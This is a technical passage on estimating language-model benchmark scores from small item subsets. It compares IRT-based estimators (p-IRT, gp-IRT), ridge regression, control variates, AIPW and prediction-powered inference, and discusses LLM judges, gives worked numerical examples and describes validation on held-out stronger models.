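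Subsets selected with the two-parameter model overstated accuracy by 8 points on average, and those selected with the Rasch model understated it by 6.5 points. Changing only the item curve therefore shifted the average estimate by 14.5 points. Each subset was half of its group, so accuracy must have been about 16 points higher on the questions selected with the two-parameter model than on the rest.

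The Rasch model favours questions that an average language model gets right half the time, and most MMLU questions were easier than that for these language models. The two-parameter model also favours questions with high discrimination, which here tended to be ones on which the language models scored well. When the researchers fitted the curves on 80% of the language models and tested on the rest, the subset score overstated the full-suite score by 10 points with the two-parameter model and 18 with the three-parameter model.

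A subset can rank models well and still have this bias. The Rasch subsets of MMLU understated the scores but ordered the models almost exactly as the full groups did, with a median rank correlation of 1.00.

Item curves can correct for the choice of items, but they do not always improve the estimate. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated 1,500 test takers and 25 items with two-parameter curves. When the test takers answered only 12 easy items, the raw average estimated their score on the whole domain with an error of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for an IRT estimate. When very able test takers answered all 25 items, the raw average had the smaller error, 0.05 against 0.09, because the IRT estimate pulled their high scores towards the middle.

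### Weighting each anchor by its cluster

One remedy is to run one anchor item per cluster and weight it by the cluster's share of the suite. If cluster c holds N_c of the suite's N items and their average score is m_c, the full-suite score is exactly

Σ (N_c/N) × m_c.

The developer knows the anchor's score s_c but not m_c, and substitutes one for the other. This gives the cluster-weighted average, Σ (N_c/N) × s_c, whose error is

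Σ (N_c/N) × (s_c − m_c).

If a cluster makes up 5% of the suite and the model passes the anchor but only 80% of the cluster, that cluster alone makes the estimate 1 percentage point too high. Errors from different clusters partly cancel if they are unrelated, but they add up if the anchors tend to be easier than the items they represent.

### Predicting the omitted items

Polo and colleagues proposed a second estimator, performance-IRT or p-IRT, which fills in the missing results with the item curves. The full-suite score is the sum of the scores on the items the developer ran and those the developer omitted, divided by N. The first sum is already known. The best prediction of each omitted score, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error, is its expected value, which for a right/wrong item is the probability of passing. The estimate is therefore

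p-IRT = [Σ(items run) sᵢ + Σ(items omitted) Pᵢ(θ̂)]/N,

where θ̂ is the new model's estimated ability. If the suite's score is an average of subject averages, each term also needs the weight that its subject implies.

Suppose the new model passes 15 of the 20 steep items in the 600-item suite. The ability at which the curve gives a 75% chance of passing is 0.73. At that ability, the model should pass 75% of the other steep items, 59% of the flat ones and 3% of the very hard ones. The expected number of passes is

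15 + 180 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.59 + 200 × 0.03 ≈ 275,

or 46% of the suite. The raw average would have given 75%.

Only 20 of the 600 terms in this estimate are recorded scores. With 100 items from a suite of 5,000, recorded scores make up 2% of the terms, and the other 98% are predictions from the item curves. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* describes p-IRT as the estimate with the smallest mean squared error under the calibrated IRT model, but this depends heavily on the model being accurate. Polo and colleagues proved that p-IRT converges to the best prediction as the number of items run grows, but their proof also assumes that the item curves are exactly right.

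How well p-IRT works thus depends on the fitted model. In a study by She and Lin, p-IRT estimated scores on a 519-question benchmark for a production agent from adaptive tests of 100 questions. With a single ability, the mean absolute error was 2.92 points, almost the same as the 2.94 for a plain average over random questions. With several abilities, it fell to 1.97. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026), a Rasch-based prediction did much worse than every other method on WMT-14, a translation test. That comparison excluded all models from the new model's family when fitting the item difficulties.

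### Blending the two estimates

The cluster-weighted average has little bias if the anchors are representative, but it is noisy when there are few of them. p-IRT can be much less noisy, especially if the ability estimate also draws on answers from other test suites, but running more items does not remove the bias from wrong curves. Polo and colleagues therefore combine them in a third estimator, generalised p-IRT or gp-IRT:

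gp-IRT = λ × weighted average + (1 − λ) × p-IRT.

To find the best λ, treat the weighted average as unbiased with variance v, and p-IRT as having bias b and no variance. The mean squared error of the blend is then

λ²v + (1 − λ)²b².

Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λv = (1 − λ)b², so

λ = b²/(v + b²).

For a random sample of n items, v is the average variance of the scores divided by n. For anchor items, Polo and colleagues divide this by a further 4 by default, on the assumption that good anchors halve the standard error. With a score variance of 0.21 and 100 anchors, v = 0.21/100/4 = 0.000525. If the IRT model's bias is 0.02, or 2 points, then b² = 0.0004 and

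λ = 0.0004/(0.000525 + 0.0004) = 0.43.

If the weighted average gives 72% and p-IRT gives 69%, the blended estimate is 70.3%. The table shows how the weight changes with the number of anchors and the bias.

| Anchors | Bias of p-IRT (points) | Standard error of weighted average (points) | Weight λ on weighted average | Typical error of blend (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
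| 100 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

The errors in the last column are optimistic. If the anchors are no better than random items, v is 0.0021 and the best weight for the second row is 0.16. Keeping the weight of 0.43 would then give a typical error of 2.3 points, which is worse than p-IRT alone. The formula also sets the variance of p-IRT to zero, which is a poor approximation when the compact set is the only evidence about ability. Both estimates then use the same answers, and their errors tend to have the same sign.

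The value of b is also a rough measure. Polo and colleagues split the source models into two groups and fit the item curves on the first. For each model in the second group, they estimate ability from half of the items and predict the score on the other half. They use the average absolute error as b. This leaves out most of the noise that a 100-item test adds to the ability estimate. It also reflects only how well the curves predict the source models, so λ stays the same even if the next model behaves quite differently.

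*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* uses a simpler weight, the share of the suite that the developer has run. With 100 items out of 5,000, the direct average gets a weight of 2%, and the other 98% goes to a regression that uses the model's estimated ability and how closely its responses resemble those of earlier models. This blend was the best or close to the best in 14 of 16 combinations of task and number of items. But the weight doesn't depend on how biased the prediction is, so it suits a developer who already has good reason to trust it.

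Blending helps most when the anchors are unreliable. In She and Lin's experiments, gp-IRT improved estimates from clustered items more than estimates from items spread evenly across the difficulty range. For the evenly spread items, the weighted average was about as accurate as gp-IRT, so a developer could leave out the IRT prediction.

### The tinyBenchmarks experiment

Polo and colleagues tested these estimators for tinyBenchmarks in early 2024. They downloaded results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six datasets, including MMLU. They used three quarters of the models as source models and estimated the scores of the rest. Estimating MMLU scores from 100 of its about 14,000 items gave an average error of about 2 points. In a random split with 99 test models, the error stayed within 4 points for all but one model, which had an extremely low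 score.

They also split the models by date. When they tested on the newest 25% of models, released over about three weeks, the average error on MMLU was 1.9 points. The results were similar when they tested on the newest 75%, released over about three months. This is encouraging, but three months is a short time, and new models on such a leaderboard were often fine-tuned copies of older ones. Rubinstein and colleagues later tested IRT-based anchors with gp-IRT on newer models and found an MMLU error of 3.25 points.

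Testing a model on 100 items instead of MMLU's 14,000 reduces the number of runs by a factor of 140, but any small sample would give most of that reduction. A fairer comparison is with a random sample, stratified by subject, that reaches the same accuracy. On MMLU, that sample needed more than 400 items. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts, it needed only 200, so the anchors and gp-IRT together halved the number of runs.

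The 40 specialised models were a harder test because a model fine-tuned for biology or finance may be strong in some MMLU subjects and weak in others. Right/wrong clusters had done badly on these models. Polo and colleagues also varied the instructions, using results from eight LLaMA models on 750 questions, each with 15 prompt templates. They concluded that the same methods could estimate a score under a new template from a few runs, which helps developers who change the prompt but not the model.

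Polo and colleagues warned that errors would be larger for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly. They suggested that a major change in architecture or training data could produce such a model, and that a rapid rise in capability could also cause errors. They recommended regularly updating the items and curves with results from newer models.

A subset that covers the full range of difficulty is safer than one concentrated at a single level. Suppose half of a suite's items are easy (b = −1) and half are hard (b = 1), all with Rasch curves, and an unusual model passes 50% of each half. Its true score is 50%. A subset of only easy items gives an ability estimate of −1, at which the curves predict a 12% pass rate on the hard items and 31% on the whole suite. A subset of only hard items gives a whole-suite estimate of 69%. A subset with equal numbers of both gives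 the correct score, although the predicted pass rate for each half is still wrong.

### Predicting the score by regression

A simpler approach is to skip the item curves and learn directly from the source models how subset scores relate to full-suite scores. In linear regression, each source model is one data point, with its scores sᵢ on the subset items as predictors and its full-suite score y as the target. The prediction is an intercept w₀ plus a weighted sum of the item scores, Σ wᵢsᵢ. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

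With 100 items and 30 source models, many sets of weights would reproduce the known scores perfectly, and most would predict new models badly. Ridge regression prevents this by penalising large weights. It minimises

Σ(source models) (y − w₀ − Σ wᵢsᵢ)² + λ Σ wᵢ²,

where λ is now the strength of the penalty, which the developer chooses by testing on held-out source models. The fit takes almost no time and works for graded scores as well as right/wrong ones. Because the intercept and weights adjust for items that are easier or harder than the suite, ridge can also be used with items selected for information.

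In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) also tried a quadratic version, kernel ridge regression. It includes products of pairs of item scores, since the effect of passing both items on the predicted score may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. On right/wrong tests with 30 or 50 source models, this version had the lowest errors when used with items that were informative about the total score and not redundant with one another. It also improved the estimates from existing anchor sets without changing the items. With only 15 source models, gp-IRT had lower errors, and on graded scores the linear version did better than the quadratic one.

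Regression pulls its predictions towards the average of the source models. Bowyer and colleagues found that it overestimated the weakest models and underestimated the strongest, and they advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. A change of scaffold, the software that gives an agent its tools and controls its steps, can also make the predictions less accurate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports that the best ridge predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when the fit left out one agent at a time, but 65% when it left out a whole scaffold. The predicted rankings were much less affected, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 across all the tests.

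### Precise estimates that are wrong

The standard error of a model-based estimate usually covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of answers, and is calculated as if the item curves or regression weights also held for the new model. In the 600-item example, suppose a formatting fault lowers the new model's pass rate on the flat items from 59% to 39% and leaves the other items unchanged. Its true score is then 39%, but p-IRT still gives 46% because the developer ran only steep items.

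Using more steep items can make the estimate misleadingly precise. Increasing their number from 20 to 180 reduces the calculated standard error from about 5 points to about 1.5. If the model still passes 75% of them, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 49% and excludes the true score. Including a few flat items in the subset could reveal the problem, because the model would fail more of them than its estimated ability predicts.

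Ridge regression is also inaccurate for models stronger than the source models. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found that its average error for these models was 13.6 points with 50 items and still 11.1 points with 200.

### The difference between two estimates

If the estimates for the old and new versions have errors e_A and e_B, the estimated difference has error e_B − e_A, so any error the two estimates share cancels. For example, if both versions have the formatting fault, p-IRT overstates both scores by about 7 points, and the estimated difference is still correct.

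If the update introduced the fault, the error remains in the difference between the scores before and after the update. Suppose the update also raises ability from 0.73 to 1. Using only the steep items, p-IRT estimates a gain of almost 4 points, from 46% to 50%, when the true score falls by almost 3 points, to 43%.

A p-IRT estimate with a single ability cannot represent an update that raises pass rates on some omitted items and lowers them on others. If the estimated ability rises, the predicted pass rate rises on every omitted item with positive discrimination. In the running example, where 400 items improve and 250 get worse, p-IRT would predict a small improvement on nearly all of those 250. The estimate of the average change may still be accurate, but the item-by-item predictions do not reveal behavioural regressions.

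Regression can also make a real difference look smaller. Suppose a developer predicts the full-suite score from the plain average of 100 items, and the part of the sampling error that the models do not share has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the source models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the regression slope is 10²/(10² + 3.2²) = 0.91. If the source models are close versions of one product and their true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the slope is 0.47, and a 3-point gain on the subset becomes a predicted gain of 1.4 points. The noise in the difference shrinks by the same factor, so regression may reduce the mean absolute error of single scores without making the better version easier to identify.

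The developer should estimate the old and new versions' scores from the same items and with the same fitted model. Suppose the old version's recorded full-suite score is 70% and the estimate for the new version is 2 points too high. Comparing the two would make a 3-point gain look like 5 points. If the developer instead estimates the old version's score from its saved answers on the compact set, any error the two estimates share cancels in the difference.

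The developer should also leave the old version out of the source models when fitting for this comparison. Bowyer and colleagues' kernel ridge predictions on ARC, a science test, had a typical error of only 0.6 points for the models used in the fit, so including the old version would make its estimate unusually accurate without reducing the new version's error. If the old version is left out, its error is more like the new version's, and the developer can measure that error against the old version's recorded full-suite score. Control variates use known averages like this score to correct the estimate without adding bias.

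## Using control variates to sharpen the comparison

In the running example, the old version scores 70% on all 5,000 items. If the developer has recorded that run, only the new version's score is uncertain. If the old version passes 72.4% of a random compact set, the set is 2.4 points too easy for it, and probably too easy for the new version as well. A control variate uses this known error to correct the new version's estimated score.

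### The estimator and its best coefficient

Let Y be the new version's score on an item and Z a second quantity that the developer knows for every item in the suite, such as the old version's score. Write Ȳ and Z̄ for their averages over the compact set and μ_Z for the average of Z over the full suite. The control-variate estimate is

Ȳ − c(Z̄ − μ_Z),

where c is a fixed coefficient. On a random sample, Z̄ equals μ_Z on average, so the correction averages to zero and the estimate is unbiased whatever the value of c. Its variance per item is

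Var(Y) − 2c Cov(Y, Z) + c² Var(Z).

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best coefficient,

c* = Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Z),

which is the slope of a regression of Y on Z. Substituting it into the variance leaves

Var(Y) − Cov(Y, Z)²/Var(Z) = (1 − r²) Var(Y),

where r is the correlation between Y and Z.

| Correlation r | Variance remaining | Standard error remaining | Items saved at equal precision |
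|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | 81% |

A weak correlation therefore saves few test prompts. But the coefficient does not have to be exact. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that every value between 0 and 2c* gives a lower variance than no correction. Values outside that range give a higher variance.

### Correcting the new version by the old one

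In the running example, the two versions have a covariance of 0.139 and a correlation of 0.68. The old version's variance is 0.21, so the best coefficient is 0.139/0.21 = 0.66. Suppose the developer draws 500 items at random. The old version passes 72.4% of them and the new version passes 75.0%. The standard errors below include the finite-suite factor.

| Coefficient | Estimated new score | Estimated gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
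|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 75.0% | 5.0 | 1.88 |
| 1 (paired difference) | 72.6% | 2.6 | 1.52 |
| 0.66 (best) | 73.4% | 3.4 | 1.38 |

With a coefficient of 1, the estimated gain is Ȳ − (Z̄ − μ_Z) − μ_Z = Ȳ − Z̄, which is the paired difference. Pairing is thus a special case of the control variate, so the best coefficient always does at least as well. To detect a 3-point gain on this suite with the usual power, the developer needs about 775 items with the best coefficient and 920 with pairing.

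For right/wrong scores, the best coefficient is the new version's pass rate on items the old version passed minus its pass rate on items the old version failed. Here those rates are 92.9% and 26.7%, so the coefficient is 0.66. Replacing an item the old version failed with one it passed therefore raises the new version's expected total by only 0.66 of a pass, and a coefficient of 1 overcorrects.

The developer can get the same estimate by reweighting. Suppose the new version passes 338 of the 362 sampled items that the old version passed, and 37 of the 138 that it failed. The old version passed 70% of the full suite and failed 30%, so the new version's estimated pass rate is 0.7 × 93.4% + 0.3 × 26.8% = 73.4%. The same counts can be used to estimate behavioural regressions. The new version fails 24 of the 362 items that the old version passed, or 6.6%, which is equivalent to 4.6% of the full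 suite.

Pairing can make the comparison less precise when the old version's full-suite score is available. If the versions disagree on more than about 20% of the items in this example, the best coefficient falls below 0.5 and a coefficient of 1 lies outside the useful range. Subtracting the recorded 70% from the new version's plain average would then be more precise than using the paired difference, a problem the developer can avoid by using the best coefficient.

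In practice the developer has to estimate c. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) shows that estimating it from the sample adds a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the standard error. With 50 items, the estimated coefficient in the example would have a standard error of about 0.10, which would add about 2% to the variance. The developer can also fix c in advance from earlier pairs of versions, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Setting c to 0.8 instead of 0.66 would raise the variance by less than 4%.

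The correction should use the old version's saved answers, because the recorded 70% is the exact average of those answers. If the developer reruns the old version on the compact set, the new answers vary around a slightly different average. Averaging several saved full runs is better than using one. For example, if 0.05 of the old version's variance of 0.21 is answer noise, averaging two saved runs lowers the standard error of the new version's score from 1.38 points to 1.29.

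The recorded average must also come from the current suite. If the developer replaces some items and the old version would now score 68%, correcting towards the recorded 70% makes the new score 1.3 points too high. The figure of 1.38 points applies to the difference on these 5,000 items. For prompts of this kind in general, it rises to 1.47 because the suite is itself a sample.

### Combining many earlier models

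The old version is usually the best single predictor of the new one, but other source models can add information. A developer can combine them into one prediction for each item:

1. Run the new version on a random compact set.
2. Fit a regression on those items, with the new version's score as the target and the source models' scores on the same item as the predictors.
3. Use the regression to predict the new version's score fᵢ on every item of the suite.
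4. Average the predictions over the suite, and add the average residual sᵢ − fᵢ on the items run.

Unlike in the ridge regression of the previous section, each item is a data point here, so the regression learns from the new version's own answers. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ(all items) fᵢ + (1/n) Σ(items run) (sᵢ − fᵢ).

Suppose the predictions average 71.0% over the suite and 73.5% on the compact set, where the new version scores 75.0%. The average residual is 1.5 points, and adding it to the suite average gives an estimate of 72.5%. If every prediction were 10 points higher, the suite average would be 81.0% and the average residual −8.5 points, so the estimate would still be 72.5%. Adding the residual removes the predictions' bias, but bad predictions still make the estimate noisier.

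Statisticians call this the augmented inverse propensity weighted (AIPW) estimator. It is a control variate with the prediction as Z and a coefficient of 1. If the predictions correlate with the new version's scores at 0.8 and have the right scale, the standard error in the 500-item example falls to 1.13 points. If answer noise contributes 0.05 to the new version's variance of 0.197, no predictor can correlate with the scores above 0.86, so the standard error cannot fall below 0.95 points.

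Zhang and colleagues introduced AIPW to benchmark prediction in their comparison of eleven methods. It was the only method that still beat a plain average over randomly chosen prompts for models stronger than the source models. Unlike with ordinary ridge predictions, developers using AIPW should include the old version among the predictors, because AIPW estimates have no shared bias that needs to cancel.

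Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a closely related method from 2023, combines a small sample of true labels with predictions for a large unlabelled set. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) shows that the original PPI is a special case of AIPW. It averages the predictions only over the items that the developer has not run, which is equivalent to using a coefficient of N/(N − n). If the developer has run 500 of 5,000 items, the coefficient is 1.11 and the loss is small. If the developer has run half the suite, the coefficient is 2, which cancels the whole gain even when the predictions are on the right scale. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best coefficient from the data, which also helps when predictions put the items in the right order but are too extreme or too cautious.

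### Fitting and correcting on different items

A regression with many source models can overfit the compact set. In the extreme case, it reproduces the new version's score on every item that was run, so the residuals are all zero and so is the correction. The estimate then combines the recorded scores with uncorrected predictions for the other items.

Cross-fitting prevents this by calculating each residual with a regression that has not seen the item. With 500 items, the developer splits them at random into five groups of 100 and fits five regressions, each on the 400 items outside one group. Each regression predicts the scores of the group it left out, and all five predict the items that the developer has not run. The estimate becomes

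sample average + λ × (average prediction on items not run − average held-out prediction on items run),

where λ = (N − n)/N corresponds to AIPW and λ = 1 to PPI. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives this formula with a general λ.

For each regression, the group left out and the items not run are both random samples of the items that regression was not fitted on. Its mean prediction is therefore the same for both in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the regression is. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) points out that this approach uses every labelled item for both fitting and correction, whereas a single split would use each item for only one of them. The usual standard error also requires the regressions to settle on similar predictions as the sample grows.

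The AIPW formula that Zhang and colleagues give for benchmarks uses the same items to fit the regression and to correct its predictions. The resulting estimate is consistent (it converges on the true score as the sample grows) but not exactly unbiased. With 50 items and dozens of source models, cross-fitting is a worthwhile precaution, although it leaves only 40 items for fitting each regression.

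### Why the items have to come from a random draw

The guarantee depends on the residuals of the items run being representative of all residuals. If the developer selects item i with probability πᵢ, the general form of AIPW is

(1/N) [Σ(all items) fᵢ + Σ(items run) (sᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ].

An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection represents ten items, so its residual counts ten times. This weight is the "inverse propensity" in the name. For a simple random sample, every πᵢ is n/N and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

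Hand-picked anchors have a selection probability of 1 and all other items have a probability of 0, so no weighting can make up for the items left out. In the 600-item suite with the formatting fault on its flat items, p-IRT estimated 46% from steep items alone when the true score was 39%. Correcting by the residuals of those steep items would change nothing, because the model does as well on them as predicted. In a random set of 60 items, about 20 would be flat, and the model would score about 20 points below the predictions on them. The average correction would be −7 points, which brings the estimate down to 39%. The estimate from a single draw would still have a standard error of about 5 points, but it would be unbiased.

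The developer can keep some hand-picked items in the set by giving them a selection probability of 1. Suppose the developer includes 40 critical items in every test and draws 460 more at random from the other 4,960. Each critical item then has a weight of 1, and each randomly drawn item has a weight of 10.8. The developer has to choose the 40 items before seeing the new version's answers.

BestRand and adaptive testing need more care because BestRand changes the items' selection probabilities by choosing among random subsets, and in an adaptive test the probabilities depend on earlier answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that sampling does not depend on earlier results, though newer extensions allow adaptive collection. A maximum-information test that always picks the top item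 still gives every other item zero probability at that step.

### Stratifying first and correcting afterwards

Stratification controls which items enter the sample, and a control variate corrects the scores afterwards, so a developer can use both. With proportional allocation, the estimate is calculated the same way as before, but the best coefficient depends on how the two versions' scores vary together within the strata.

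Suppose the new version gains 3 points in each of the three difficulty bands from the stratification example. With 500 items, the standard error of its score is 1.46 points with stratification alone and 1.38 with the control variate alone. Using both reduces it to 1.28, with a best coefficient of 0.46. This coefficient is lower than without stratification because the bands already account for much of what the two versions have in common. Keeping the coefficient at 1 would bring the standard error back to 1.52, since stratification doesn't reduce the error when the average paired difference is the same in every band.

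Saldías, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation*, tested the combination on expert ratings of translations. They simulated having an expert rate 5% to 50% of a test set and estimated the expert's average rating for the whole set. They used the source documents as strata and combined ten automatic quality metrics into one control variate. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 25.

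| Method | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 0.171 | 0.290 |
| Stratified by document | 0.158 | 0.250 |
| Control variate | 0.158 | 0.246 |
| Both | 0.147 | 0.224 |
| Stratified by metric score, with control variate | 0.156 | 0.244 |

Combining stratified sampling with control variates reduced the error by 14% and 23% when the strata came from documents. When the strata came from the metrics, adding the control variate barely helped, because both techniques used the same information. On separate test data, the combination reduced the error by 21% for Chinese to English, but only by 7% each for English to German and English to Russian.

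The formula predicts these modest gains fairly well. The best single metric for English to German had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings, which should lower the error by 9%, and the measured reduction was 8%. Optimal allocation gave worse estimates than random sampling did, with errors of 0.213 and 0.356, apparently because the metrics estimated the variance within each document poorly. Saldías and colleagues recommend proportional allocation and advise caution about the estimated coefficient when there are 30 items or fewer.

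### Automatic judges and human labels

For open-ended answers, human grading can cost far more than running the model. To reduce the number of human grades needed, a developer can have a language model judge every answer, have people grade a random sample, and use the judge's score as the control variate. The judge has to score many more answers than people do, because the correction depends on an accurate average of the judge's scores. If people grade half of the judged answers, the variance reduction is only half as large as with an unlimited number of judged answers.

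Chaganty and colleagues tried this in 2018 with automatic text-similarity metrics and 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions. It reduced the cost by only 7–13%. They split the variance of a human score into σ_f², the real differences between answers, and σ_a², the noise of individual graders. The control variate reduces only the first part:

Var = [σ_f²(1 − r²) + σ_a²]/n.

For most of Chaganty and colleagues' grading questions, the two parts were similar in size. If they are equal, even a perfect metric saves only half of the labels. With a correlation of 0.31, which they measured for one question-answering system, the saving is about 5%. They also proved that no other unbiased estimator using the same metric has a lower worst-case variance. Larger savings therefore require a better metric or less noisy grading. Asking graders to edit a summary and measuring how much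 they changed, instead of using a rating scale, cut the graders' variance to about a third.

Language model judges have increased the savings slightly. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. They used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and from MT-Bench, a smaller set of conversations. Skywork-8B is a reward model, trained to score answers by how much people would like them.

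| Judge | Human labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Human labels saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned on human votes | 24.8% | 12.6% |

For each model under test, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the judge only on votes about other models, so the gain carries over to a new model. The fraction of labels saved equals r², which a developer can estimate from a small pilot before paying for the full set. In repeated simulations, this forecast matched the actual saving almost exactly. The same method can replace some calls to an expensive judge with calls to a cheap one. On Chatbot Arena, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model as the cheap judge saved 22.8% of GPT-4's judgements.

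A more recent judge still seems to offer only a small saving when the goal is to measure human preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of about 55,000 human comparisons. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, the correlation would be 0.37, which would reduce the number of human comparisons needed by 13%. People often disagree about which answer is better, and no judge can predict the variation in votes that comes from this disagreement.

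When answers are scored right or wrong, the judge's accuracy limits how much it can reduce the number of true labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, no debiasing method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

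Dorner and colleagues also show why the correction matters for comparing versions. Suppose a new version correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. If the judge's answers serve as the key, each of these extra correct answers counts as an error, and a better version gets a lower score. The judge's bias can therefore differ between two versions, so the developer needs human or other true labels for answers from both. Even a judge that agrees with people 95% of the time can be biased by up to 5 points in either direction, more than the 3-point gain in the running example.

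### Evidence from successive versions

*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier evaluation rounds to improve the estimates from a new round in which only ordinary annotators graded the outputs. The data came from a company that tests models for generating 3D objects. HERO first estimates each annotator's error rates from earlier rounds in which experts had graded some of the same outputs. It then applies a control variate, such as prompt features or labels predicted by GPT-5, whose average comes from the larger historical data.

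The control variate reduced the standard deviation of the estimates by about 5–10%, equivalent to 11–23% more labels. Correcting for the annotators helped more. In the test on defective objects, a majority vote was off by 13 percentage points on average, the annotator correction reduced this to 6.2, and the control variate reduced it further to 4.8. Both steps assume that the annotators stay as reliable as in earlier rounds and that the prompts have a similar mix of features. If the mix changes, the historical average is no longer the right one to correct towards. Prompt features are a much weaker predictor than the old version's result on the same item, which may explain the small gain.

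A developer who controls both versions can raise their correlation by coordinating their random choices. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on scoring only the responses that matter to a comparison, draw a response from the old version and let the new version keep it with probability

min(1, p_new/p_old),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the two versions give to that response. Otherwise the new version draws from the responses it favours more than the old version does. Each version still produces every response with its usual probability, but the two give the same response as often as possible. Much of the answer noise then cancels in the paired difference.

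Zhang and colleagues tested this on three training runs of a small model, comparing the starting version with three later checkpoints. With 16 responses per prompt, combining coordinated sampling with selective scoring lowered the standard error by 23–28%. Reaching a target precision took eight coordinated responses per prompt instead of sixteen independent ones, which cut the cost of generation and scoring by 46–51%.

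The method requires the exact probability of each complete response under both versions, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. It also saves less scoring as the versions become more different. In one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of responses that needed no score fell from 84.9% after 2 training steps to 56.3% after 8 and 4.1% after 32.

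## Testing whether the subset gives the right answer for new models

A compact set can closely reproduce the source models' scores and still give a poor estimate of the next model's score, because the developer used the source models to choose the items or fit the predictions. A fair test needs models that were not used to build the set and whose full-suite scores are known. Holding out a random quarter of past models may not be enough, because they will mostly resemble the other three quarters, whereas the next version may be stronger than all of them.

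### A validation procedure

If the response matrix is large enough, the test needs no new runs:

1. Set some models aside as test models, such as the most recent ones, the strongest ones or a whole model family.
2. Using only the remaining source models, choose the items, fit any item curves or regression weights and settle all tuning choices.
3. Look up each test model's answers to the chosen items, estimate its full-suite score and compare the estimate with the recorded score.
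4. Do the same with many random subsets of equal size, using the plain average.
5. Repeat the procedure with other splits of the models, and record the worst results as well as the average.

Without step 4, the developer cannot tell how much of the accuracy comes from the method and how much any sample of that size would have given. Having near-copies of a model on both sides of the split also makes the results look too good. Bowyer and colleagues, who had results for some models at several temperatures, kept all of each model's results on the same side.

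The developer should separately report the score error, the ranking of all the test models and the share of pairs ranked correctly, because a subset can do well on one measure and poorly on another. An error shared by all the models doesn't change their order, but small errors that differ between models can reverse two with close scores. For example, if three models have true scores of 60%, 62% and 75%, estimates of 61.5%, 60.5% and 75% have a mean absolute error of only 1 percentage point but reverse the first two models.

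Kendall's τ, a common measure of ranking accuracy, is the share of model pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If τ is 0.8, 10% of the pairs are in the wrong order.

### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on 19 benchmarks: six from HELM-Lite, five from GLUE, seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the image-classification test ImageNet. Each benchmark had between 277 and 50,000 items and results for 83 to 448 models. Each of the eleven methods could use only 50 items per target model.

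They split the models into sources and targets in two ways. In the first split, a random 75% of the models were sources and the rest were targets, so the two groups were similar. In the second, the lowest-scoring half were sources and the top 30% were targets. They repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, and its change relative to the error of a plain average over random items.

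| Method | Error, similar models | Change | Error, stronger models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | – | 4.6 | – |
| Random items, ridge regression | 2.9 | −37% | 13.6 | +203% |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | −42% | 12.8 | +186% |
| Random items, missing results filled in from a few common patterns (PCA) | 3.7 | −21% | 14.9 | +225% |
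| Lasso, a regression that gives most items zero weight | 3.6 | −22% | 16.6 | +281% |
| Items and weights learned together | 3.0 | −36% | 8.2 | +86% |
| Anchor Points, cluster weights | 4.9 | +4% | 5.6 | +22% |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | −21% | 13.4 | +211% |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | −25% | 5.1 | +16% |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | −30% | 4.7 | +5% |
| AIPW | 3.3 | −30% | 4.0 | −13% |

(The percentages are averages of the changes on individual benchmarks, so they differ slightly from the change in the average error.)

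For similar models, most of the improvement came from the prediction step. Ridge regression on random items beat gp-IRT, which chooses its items by clustering, and searching through 10,000 subsets lowered the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Ridge regression also took only 0.02 seconds to fit on ImageNet, while gp-IRT took 29 minutes.

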